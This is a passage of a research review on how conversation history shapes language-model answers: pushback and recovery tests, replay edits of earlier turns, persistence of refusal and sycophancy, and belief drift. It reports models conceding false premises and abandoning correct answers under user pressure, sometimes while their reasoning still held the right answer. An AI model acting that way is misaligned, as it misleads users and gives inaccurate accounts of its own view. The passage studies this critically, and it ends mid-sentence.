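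Some changes of answer under pressure are improvements. On arithmetic problems, pushback often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and 85% to 94% of those replies reached the correct verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its verdict without redoing the calculation, and when faced with an opposing opinion it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Simply counting changes would miss this difference between the models. It would also be misleading in a recovery test, because a model that has used the objection to correct a mistake shouldn't return to its clean answer.

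### Pressure or evidence

Pressure is meant to add no evidence, but a user's answer may itself be evidence, since people are often right about their own affairs. An assistant that ignored every unsupported statement would be useless.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into two requirements. They give the model one of two passages that support opposite conclusions, and vary how strongly a user claims authority for one of those conclusions. *Pressure independence* requires the answer to stay the same at every level of pressure when the passage is fixed. *Evidence responsiveness* requires the answer to change when the passage does, at any level of pressure. A model that always repeats its first answer meets the first requirement but fails the second, so it would pass a test that only varied the pressure.

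Shnaidman's retraction condition fits this distinction well because a user's claim might deserve some weight until the user says it was wrong. After that, the claim no longer supports any answer, and the clean answer becomes the right standard. The trusted-evidence condition shows that the models do respond to evidence, but they fail by continuing to respond to a claim after the user has withdrawn it.

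Naming an answer has a large effect of its own. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and varied only the user's second message. The figures count how many answers changed:

| The user's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

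Objecting to a model's answer without suggesting another makes its answers unstable but seldom leads it to the correct one. In Shnaidman's protocol, the pressure includes a specific answer three times, while the withdrawal includes none. The effect of the pressure may therefore seem more lasting than it is, partly because rejecting an answer without offering another is a weak way to correct it.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same imbalance in SycEval, an established pushback benchmark. SycEval compares objections that arrive before the model's answer with objections that arrive after it. In its two milder forms, only the early objection names an answer. When Gupta and colleagues changed the late objection to name one too, models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often, and the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

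They also moved the instruction on answer format from the objection into the question. On the same 36 questions, this made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often. Shnaidman's test avoids this problem because every prompt it compares ends with the instruction to reply with a letter.

### Tests that only increase the load

Some experiments apply much more pressure but never take it away. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (Schessl, 2026) treats a conversation like a metal sample in a testing machine, with pushback as the load and a change of position as the break. It analyzes 7,800 existing conversations with models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5. The models gave up their position in 34% of debates, 66% of conversations about a false premise, and 76% of those about a stereotype.

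Engineers distinguish elastic deformation, which disappears when the load is removed, from plastic deformation, which remains. Schessl likens one group of measurements to accumulated plastic deformation, but the user in these conversations only ever increases the pressure, so we can't tell from the data whether the change is permanent. The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed closely on which debates ended in a change of position, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa was only 0.36 for false premises.

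Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the pressure to 25 turns. A second language model plays a mistaken user and adapts each message to the last reply. The table gives the share of 100 questions with a false premise on which each model had endorsed the premise or failed to correct it at the start:

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
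| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Few of these cases were initial failures, which made up 2% to 8% of the questions. Newer commercial models therefore still give in to sustained pressure. Whether they would recover is unknown, because each conversation ends when the model endorses the premise. For the three models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 83% of the cases that Tang and colleagues could check, even though the model conceded in its visible answer. Such a model might return to the correct position quickly once the user relents, but testing this would require continuing the conversation past the concession.

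### Pushing in the opposite direction

In Shnaidman's experiment, the user raises the pressure in three steps, then drops it, and never argues for the other side. The experiment therefore measures an analogue of remanence, the magnetisation left when the field returns to zero, but not of coercivity, the opposite field needed to remove that magnetisation. There seems to be no published experiment in which a user talks a model out of a right answer and then pushes equally hard to bring the model back to it.

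Several studies compare pushes in both directions, but use different questions for each direction. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests helpful and misleading persuasion on nine models. After three misleading turns on MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o, the most robust model, kept its correct position in only 27% of cases. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the same pushback turned 42% to 43% of right answers wrong and only 12.5% to 14% of wrong answers right. Part of this difference arises because a model can replace a right answer with any of several wrong ones, but can replace a wrong answer with only one right one.

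*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) avoids that problem by naming the answer. Six simulated colleagues state their choices, and the model then answers again. Compared with a divided group, a unanimous wrong group raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while a unanimous right group raised the rate of helpful changes by 19. These are averages across four small open-weight models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, however, followed the unanimous group about as often when it was wrong (95.5% of cases) as when it was right (98.2%). Its increase was smaller for right answers only because the divided group had already led it to correct 56% of its errors. The other three models followed right groups less often than wrong ones, but Qu and colleagues note that questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

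Hysteresis requires pushing the same answer away and back, so none of these asymmetries qualifies. Tran comes closer by following errors over several turns. For 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice, a third message with the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. But these errors were the model's own, and starting a fresh conversation fixed none of them, whereas in Shnaidman's experiment it removes the effect of the pressure completely. A fresh conversation is therefore a quick way to tell whether an error comes from the history or from the model.

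The closest result to a reversal concerns a model's internal representations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a long conversation about chakras in which these representations gradually shifted. The researchers then added a final exchange in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The representations moved part of the way back. Because the exchange contains both the user's message and the model's criticism, the result doesn't show which of them caused the partial reversal, or whether the model's later answers would also have changed.

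## Rewriting earlier turns to find which ones matter

Shnaidman's experiment left open whether a model keeps the pushed answer because of the user's insistence or because of its own earlier answers. A researcher can address this question with replay by replacing the model's earlier answers with neutral text, leaving the user's messages as they are, and asking the model for the final answer again.

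Studies of people have no equivalent, because an interviewer can't remove one answer from a respondent's memory and continue the interview from there.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading the transcript of a failed run can spot an early mistake but can't tell whether it caused the failure. They distinguish four kinds of edit: correcting an error, attributing the same words to a different speaker, substituting neutral or idealised text of the same length, and inserting an error. The choice of edit determines what the experiment measures. In one experiment they describe, Chen and colleagues presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own reasoning or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing only the speaker made models explicitly correct the claims 23 to 93 percentage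 points more often.

### Replacing all the earlier answers

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, from September 2026, applies neutral replacement to its split instructions, with the same five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The six kinds of task are function calls (commands to other software), programming, database queries, arithmetic, describing tables and summarising documents. The researchers replaced every assistant answer except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model regenerate the last answer at temperature zero.

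Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain of 0.027 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041, so it is small but probably real. It also combines large effects in opposite directions:

| Conversations | Change in score |
|---|---|
| All | +0.027 |
| Function calls | +0.223 |
| Database queries | +0.036 |
| Programming | −0.133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 |

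The interval for database queries includes zero. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model that did worse on average without its earlier answers, and the published figures imply that the other four gained about 0.07 each.

The study doesn't explain why the tasks differ. One plausible reason is that a function call is short enough to write afresh from the user's messages, so an earlier wrong attempt can only mislead the model, whereas an earlier draft of a program may contain useful work. Earlier answers can also remind the model of the user's requirements. In one part of the benchmark *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), removing the assistant's answers often hurt performance, apparently because good answers had restated safety or compliance conditions that were easy to overlook in the user's messages.

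Replacing answers with one word also makes the transcript much shorter, which might help by itself. To test this, the researchers took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original answer. The score rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and by 0.069 with the short ones, so shortening alone doesn't explain the effect. Both gains are larger than 0.027 because this is a different, smaller sample. The control can't show which property of the original answers mattered, such as their mistakes, their format or simply that they attempted a solution.

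Four of the tasks have only two outcomes, success and failure. In these, replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures (14.7%). The percentages make the effect look more one-sided than it is, because successful conversations outnumbered failed ones by more than two to one. Overall, the success rate rose from 69% to 75%.

### Editing one answer at a time

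Replacing everything doesn't show which answers mattered. To find out, the researchers started with the 977 conversations in which splitting the instruction had clearly lowered the score. They used a fixed rule to select up to eight for each combination of model and task, for a total of 237. In each conversation, they replaced one earlier answer with "Acknowledged", let the model rewrite all the answers after it, and scored the last one. They did this separately for every earlier answer, producing 1,440 edited versions, or about six per conversation.

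At least one edit raised the score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). In the average conversation, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% hurt. An edit's effect correlated only weakly with its relative position in the conversation (−0.14) and had almost no correlation with its distance from the final message. A rule such as "delete the oldest answers" would therefore miss many of the answers that matter.

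The 63.7% figure combines two very different results. In the tasks with only success and failure, 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%) had an edit that turned failure into success. The other 75 improved conversations were among the 80 with graded scores (94%). A newly written summary rarely gets exactly the same score as the old one, so one of several attempts will usually score higher. Ignoring changes of 0.01 or less only reduces the 75 to 72. All the harmful edits must also come from the graded tasks, because a conversation that has already failed can't score lower.

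Selecting failures inflates these counts. If a model solves a task in half of all runs, and a researcher reruns only the failures without any edit, about half will succeed, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The selected conversations had to succeed with the complete instruction and fail with the split one, so they probably include some that failed by chance.

Counting a conversation if any one of several edits helps inflates the result further. If each of six edits had only a 10% chance of being followed by success, for reasons unrelated to the edit, then the share of conversations with at least one success would be

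1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

This is close to the observed 48.4%, although the calculation assumes that the six outcomes are independent. Modest chance variation could therefore produce a count of this size, but the edits may still have had an effect. Of the 151 conversations with a helpful edit, 100 had more than one, and the researchers conclude that sensitivity to history is often spread over several turns. But a conversation that failed by bad luck would show the same pattern, because it would tend to succeed after any edit.

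The researchers tested whether some effects were repeatable. They chose the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 cases (71.7%), all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, hurt or changed nothing. This suggests that the edited conversations behave fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the original failures would have recurred. If a model solves a task in 95% of runs but happened to fail in the recorded one, a useless edit will usually appear to help in all three runs.

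The study also examined Qwen3-14B's internal representations. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed the representations at later turns slightly more than edits that had no effect. No single internal measure identified the influential answers across all the tasks tested, so replays are still needed to find them.

### What an unedited rerun would show

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* compares its edited runs only with the recorded conversation. It lacks a control in which the researcher keeps the original answer at the chosen turn, lets the model rewrite everything after it, and counts how often the outcome changes.

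The average gain of 0.027 is fairly reliable even without this control. Nobody selected those 2,973 conversations for their outcomes, so unedited reruns should score about the same on average as the recorded ones. The counts of rescues and harms are less reliable, because chance should turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures between two unedited runs. If all 195 harms were due to chance, we would expect about 195 of the 303 rescues to be due to chance too, leaving only about 108 attributable to the edit.

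Chance probably accounts for much less than that, because the model rewrote only one answer in this part of the study, at temperature zero. Chance has more effect when the model rewrites more answers. At temperature zero, Laban and Hayashi found a gap of about 30 points between GPT-4o's better and worse runs when the instruction was split across messages, but only about 3 points when the complete instruction came in one message. Chance can therefore affect the one-at-a-time edits, after which the model rewrites several answers, much more than the replacement of all answers at once.

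AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can succeed on one run and fail when the same task is repeated. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero in three agent systems. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Failures were more stable, since up to three fresh attempts solved only 6.9% of 536 failed tasks. These were difficult tasks on websites, some of which responded differently on a second visit, so the figures don't apply to ordinary conversations.

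Some failed conversations succeed when rerun without any edit, and the rate at which this happens has to be measured on the same conversations as the edits. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a retry guided by a diagnosis of the error fixed 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls redrawing a step without changing anything else the "null intervention". Shah warns that if the model rewrites everything after the chosen step, an irrelevant early step can look influential, because redrawing it gives more later steps a chance to change, including the one that decided the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redrawing still changes the result. In the one-at-a-time edits, influence did not correlate with distance from the end, which suggests that this problem didn't affect the results much.

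A more direct remedy is to give every edit its own control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore an agent's run to the point just before a chosen step, replace that step, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original step, which serves as a placebo:

effect of the edit = success rate after the new step − success rate after the original step

They also use unedited replays to screen the failures. They start with 78 failures on tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts, and discard any run that succeeds in more than 20% of its unedited replays. This removes 16 runs, about a fifth of the total, which were too unstable for a study of causes even though the agent had repeatedly failed those tasks.

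When a model uses tools, the researcher also has to restore the tools and files to their earlier state, and errors in this step can go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies of each saved state behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 cases when 20% did. This happened because the saved state did not include the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. Since copies can match each other without matching the original run, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited copy with the original before interpreting any edit.

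### Earlier answers in real chats

People rarely reveal a prepared instruction one piece at a time. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* instead uses 350 real chats with five to ten exchanges each. It tested Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025. The researchers had each model answer the same user message after reading either the full transcript or one of four reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The table shows for how many of the four models each reduced version did about as well as the full transcript:

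| What the model reads besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User turns and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User turns, with a placeholder for each answer | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard, since it allows for a clear but limited advantage of the full transcript. Even so, the models apparently needed the gist of the earlier answers but seldom the full text.

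Despite the study's title, the earlier answers in this comparison came from the original chats, not from the models being tested. The researchers also ran a version in which each model read its own earlier answers. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model did better with placeholders than with the full transcript, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full transcript.

Many messages in real chats don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that stand alone, such as describing an imaginary film by a different director. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier answer, such as to use Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail, as in "The second one is wrong", which the model can't interpret without seeing its earlier answer. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn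 Human-AI Conversations* (2026) makes the same distinction to explain why leaving out the assistant's answers works very well on some tests and scores 0% on others. The average effect of removing history therefore depends heavily on the mix of messages in the dataset.

The study also searched for errors that models copied from earlier answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 729 answers by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier task or assumption instead of following the new request, but it also reused unsuitable code and repeated false facts. In another example, Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, although adults narrate both. When the user then asked for an abstract, the model included both titles again. It left them out when its earlier answers were hidden.

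To check whether the content of the earlier answers was responsible, the researchers took the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories. They replaced the earlier assistant turns with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no copied errors in the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers retested only flagged answers, some of which the judge might have cleared on a second look anyway. Replacing the earlier mistake with random text also left the model nothing to copy. A better test would measure whether the new answers were correct.

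The random text also had an effect of its own. In one case, GPT-5.2 generated an apology for its earlier replies being "unrelated garbage text". No replacement is completely neutral, and a series of one-word acknowledgements may also influence a model, perhaps by making another very short answer more likely. Testing two or three replacements would show how much a result depends on their wording.

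### Users who cannot react

Both studies keep the user's messages fixed while they change the assistant's answers. Suppose an assistant claims that flat B has a lift, and the user replies, "No, it only has stairs." If a researcher replaces the claim with "Acknowledged", the user is now correcting a claim that is no longer in the conversation. If the assistant had originally said "Acknowledged", the user would probably have written something else.

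Replay with fixed messages therefore measures a *controlled direct effect*, which here is the influence an earlier answer has on the model through the transcript while the user's messages stay the same. The *total effect* also includes the user's reaction, and the two effects can have opposite signs. The false claim about the lift might make the model more likely to recommend B, but it might also prompt the user to mention the stairs, which they would otherwise have forgotten to do, and this could make the model less likely to recommend B overall. If the replay removes the claim but keeps the correction, the model still sees the information about the stairs but is no longer influenced by the claim.

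*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* acknowledges this limit and describes the effects it reports as conditional on the recorded user messages. The problem is relatively mild in its data because each user message mainly delivers the next piece of a prepared instruction, though a simulated user chose and reworded the pieces in response to the conversation. The problem is more serious in real chats, where nearly two thirds of the later messages refer to something earlier.

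Another language model could play the user and react to the assistant's replies, but this adds a new source of error. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that fully simulated participants produced conversations unlike those of real people. The researchers instead rewrote a single message from a real participant, kept everything before it fixed, and examined only the assistant's next turn. Fixed messages cause no problem over a single turn, because the user hasn't had a chance to react yet.

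Another compromise is to keep the new conversation close to the recorded one. When *Tokengeist* (2026) replays conversations with a simulated user, it generates up to four versions of each assistant reply and picks the one most similar to the original. If none is similar enough, which happened for less than 2% of replies, it uses the original. This ensures that the user's next message still makes sense. But in a study of edited turns, the same rule would discard the largest changes that an edit causes, making the edited turn seem less important than it was.

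The problem grows with the distance between the edited answer and the scored one. If a researcher edits the second answer and scores the third, the user has had one chance to react to the edit. By the twentieth answer, the user has had eighteen, and the recorded messages become less likely to match what that user would have written.

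## Persistence and drift over long conversations

A replay with fixed user messages becomes harder to interpret as the conversation gets longer, so most studies of long conversations record the model's answers turn by turn without editing the conversation. These studies can follow a behaviour for twenty turns, but a pattern in the recorded answers doesn't by itself show that earlier answers caused later ones.

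### Runs of the same behaviour

A model that has just refused a request may be more likely to refuse the next one. Simhi and colleagues measured this tendency to repeat a behaviour for refusal, hallucination (which they define as any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy (where the user's confidence or self-doubt sways the model's verdict on an answer). They built 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of six question sets and three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). A program marked whether each answer showed the behaviour, for example by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A manual check of 900 answers found 6.5% mislabelled.

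They then fitted a two-state *Markov chain*, a statistical model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal with probability 0.67. The probability of a refusal was therefore 0.90 after a refusal but only 0.33 after any other answer. If p is the probability of a refusal at one turn, the probability at the next turn is:

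next p = 0.90 × p + 0.33 × (1 − p) = 0.33 + 0.57 × p

Simhi and colleagues add the two "stay" probabilities, 0.90 and 0.67, and call the sum the *trace*. A model without memory has a trace of 1. Here the trace is 1.57, and the excess of 0.57 is the fraction of any difference in refusal probability that remains after each turn. Suppose the model has just refused in one conversation and complied in another. The two refusal probabilities differ by 57 percentage points at the next turn, 32 at the second, and 6 at the fifth, when both are close to their long-run level of 77%.

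In a chain with these numbers, history loses most of its influence within five turns, although the paper describes such a model as "trapped" by its history. The chain also has only one long-run level, so it can lag behind a change but can't stay permanently in a different state. It leaves out the additional, much smaller influence of answers from two and three turns back.

The second refusal dataset, Do-Not-Answer, had a trace of 1.59. The two sycophancy datasets had traces of 1.33 and 1.14, and the two hallucination datasets had traces of 1.13 and 1.12. With a trace of 1.13, about 2% of a difference remains after two turns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of 2025, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on hallucination and sycophancy. Simhi and colleagues didn't test them on refusal because the companies' filters would have interfered.

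### Persistence or similar questions

The order of the questions could also explain these runs. To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues followed each question with the most similar one remaining. Models tend to respond to similar requests in similar ways, so refusals would come in runs even if the model answered each question without seeing the earlier ones.

Economists face the same problem with employment records, because people who worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under *true state dependence*, working changes a person's later chances of working, for example by teaching them skills. Under *spurious state dependence*, people differ from the start in ways the data don't show, and past employment is only a sign of who was likely to work anyway.

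Heckman illustrates the difference between true and spurious dependence with people who repeatedly draw balls from their own urns, where a red ball stands for a period of work. The dependence is true if each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, and spurious if the urns just contain different mixtures. In another version, someone replaces some of the balls at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws still help predict the next one, and recent draws predict it best, although no draw affects any other. A conversation that moves gradually through similar questions works like this last urn.

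An invented example shows how large the spurious effect can be. Suppose a model without memory refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 20% of milder ones. Three quarters of the requests are dangerous, and each kind comes in long stretches. Ignoring the few places where the stretches meet, a refusal follows a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal follows a non-refusal with probability 0.68. These are almost exactly the SORRY-Bench figures, even though no answer in this example influences the next.

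Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant controls. In one, they shuffled the questions. In the other, they used a smaller pool of questions so that the same question came up after different kinds of answer, and compared Llama-3.1-8B's responses. The last column of the table adds up the stay probabilities they report for this second control:

| Question set | Trace, similar questions in a row | Trace, shuffled | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
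|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, hesitant user who is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user who is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling the questions reduced the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that history loses its influence when a conversation jumps between topics. But a model without memory would also produce runs when similar questions are adjacent and none when they are shuffled, so this control can't distinguish between the two explanations.

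Holding the question fixed is a better test. With the question fixed on Do-Not-Answer, a previous refusal raised the probability of another by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 59 in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact, since the 59 is an average over three models, but it suggests that most of the apparent persistence of refusal comes from the similarity of neighbouring questions. The evidence for true dependence is relatively stronger for sycophancy, where most of the excess over 1 remains.

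Even when the final question is the same, the earlier questions differ. Refusals probably follow more dangerous requests than normal answers do, so the earlier request, rather than the refusal, may be what affects the model's next response. To separate the two effects, a researcher could take the same request and write a refusal after it in one version of the conversation and a normal answer in another, as Armstrong did with single words. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their main analysis doesn't establish causation.

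The conversation clearly has some influence, however. Of the questions that came up more than once in Llama's conversations, 8% to 33%, depending on the dataset, produced the behaviour in one case and not in another. The software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain this. But for three of the six datasets, the variation was about as common in shuffled conversations. The variation also doesn't show which part of the history was responsible.

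Heckman's remedy for employment data is to give each person their own baseline. For conversations, this means comparing each answer with its clean baseline. Some of the effect may remain after this correction. Heckman found that among married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment still affected later employment after he allowed for differences between the women, but that poor corrections greatly exaggerated its influence.

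### What the hidden states add

For the open-weight models, Simhi and colleagues also recorded the *hidden state* at the first token of each answer, which is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the network. They averaged these lists separately for answers with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination.

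Larger angles went with higher traces across all combinations of model and question set (rank correlation 0.78). Much of this pattern comes from differences between the three behaviours, since refusal has both the largest angles and the highest traces. With only 18 points in three clusters, other differences between the behaviours could also produce the correlation.

A stronger reason for doubt is that shuffling the conversations removed most of the persistence but hardly changed the angles, which still ranged from 32 to 69 degrees for refusal. The angle therefore seems to measure how differently the model represents refusing and complying, and a large difference doesn't necessarily make it hard to switch between them.

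Another measure gives contrary evidence. If conversation history makes a model resist change, its hidden state should move only part of the way when its behaviour changes. The hidden state moved 77% of the way on average, but it moved 94% on SORRY-Bench, where persistence appeared strong, and only about half on TriviaQA, where persistence was weak. Simhi and colleagues call these results mixed.

### Opinions before and after a long task

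Other studies skip the turns in between and compare answers before and after a long task. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model to choose between two opposing statements, gave it a task that filled the transcript with text, and then asked again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In the reading task, the model read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, and in the research task it looked up material on the web. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed:

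| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The debate figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the debates used moral dilemmas and safety questions on which the two models initially disagreed, while the other tasks used 51 questions about political issues such as gun control. When a model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers. Its opinions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while its choices of action in related scenarios kept changing as the conversation got longer.

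These percentages also include any answers that would have changed merely because someone asked again. Geng and colleagues do not subtract these changes, although Huang and Zhang did in their pushback tests, so we don't know how much of a 13.5% shift is due to reading.

Reading generally moved the models' opinions toward the side the text supported. This is some evidence that the changes weren't just random switching, which wouldn't depend on the text's politics. The shifts after conservative texts are weaker evidence because the models mostly started with progressive answers, so random switching alone would have moved them in a conservative direction on balance. Random switching can't explain a shift toward progressive answers after progressive texts.

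Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific passages caused the change by hiding the 10 to 200 sentences most similar to each survey question. In a selected set of conservative texts, Grok 4's rate of change was 90% with the full text and 83% to 90% with these sentences hidden. The general slant of a text may therefore matter more than what it says about the issue, though the search for similar sentences could have missed relevant arguments.

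### Controls for asking again

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), the user followed each multiple-choice mathematics question with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", repeated nine times without new information. With "Think again", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. In a control where the user instead repeated the original question nine times, accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, so the decline came from the prompts and not just from the number of turns.

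However, accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. A control for individual changes of opinion has to count every changed answer, as Kim and Cho did with their repeated fixed-order passes.

Repeating a question also doesn't reproduce the effect of a long conversation on another subject. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuading an AI agent changes how it carries out a later web research task. Even a neutral conversation of the same length changed how long the agent worked and how many websites it covered. The persuaded agent covered about as many websites as an agent with no earlier conversation. Persuasion therefore seems to change the number of websites covered when compared with a neutral conversation, but hardly at all when compared with no conversation.

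### Where repeated answers settle

He and colleagues also fitted a Markov chain, with right and wrong answers as its two states. It predicts the accuracy a model would eventually reach if the user kept asking forever:

long-run accuracy = p(wrong to right) / [ p(right to wrong) + p(wrong to right) ]

With "Are you sure?", the chain predicts that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy will fall from 41.4% to 25.8%. The lowest accuracy observed over the ten turns was 36.4%, so most of the predicted drop is extrapolation. The chain also assumes that every right answer is equally likely to change. A model may instead keep its answers to easy questions and repeatedly change its answers to hard ones, which makes a long-run forecast uncertain.

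Part of the predicted decline may come from the model switching answers at random. The mathematics questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, not far below the predicted 25.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two percentage points as the user repeated the prompts. He and colleagues suggest that this model was switching from wrong guesses to right ones by chance. Random switching pulls accuracy toward the guessing rate from either side, so accuracy can level off even if the model keeps changing its answers.

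In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for *attractors* in conversations between two models. Attractors are patterns that a system tends to settle into from different starting points. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with seven models, pairing each model with a copy of itself or with a different model. To compare the replies, they converted each one into 384 numbers that represent its content and style.

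When models talked to copies of themselves, the replies started out similar and then diverged into regions typical of each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, increasingly stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. The same general pattern appeared when the models discussed a topic without assigned sides, and repeated runs ended in similar regions, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the debate format or on chance in a single run.

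The separation score that Ko and Geiping report is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. That distance includes the spread within each model's replies, so the score can't be below 1, and two models with exactly the same distribution of replies would score 2. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation, and their reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08.

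When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measure how far each model moved on a scale from 0, its usual end point, to 1, its partner's usual end point. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.27 of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. The debates don't show whether the partner's influence would last. A researcher could test this by replacing the partner halfway through with a copy of the first model and checking whether the conversation returns to that model's usual end point.

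Models can also settle into a region without becoming more extreme. In discussions without assigned sides, the models' stated opinions stabilised at different levels on a five-point scale. In debates between different models, some moved toward the middle, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout.

### A pull back to a stable level

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that conversations steadily deteriorate. It measured how much a model's predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn, using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In one test, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage in a formal style while the user pushed for a more conversational one. In another, it played a customer shopping or booking flights. The tested models included Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B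 and Qwen2-7B.

The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. To look for a force that pulls it back, Dongre and colleagues compared each turn's divergence with the change that followed:

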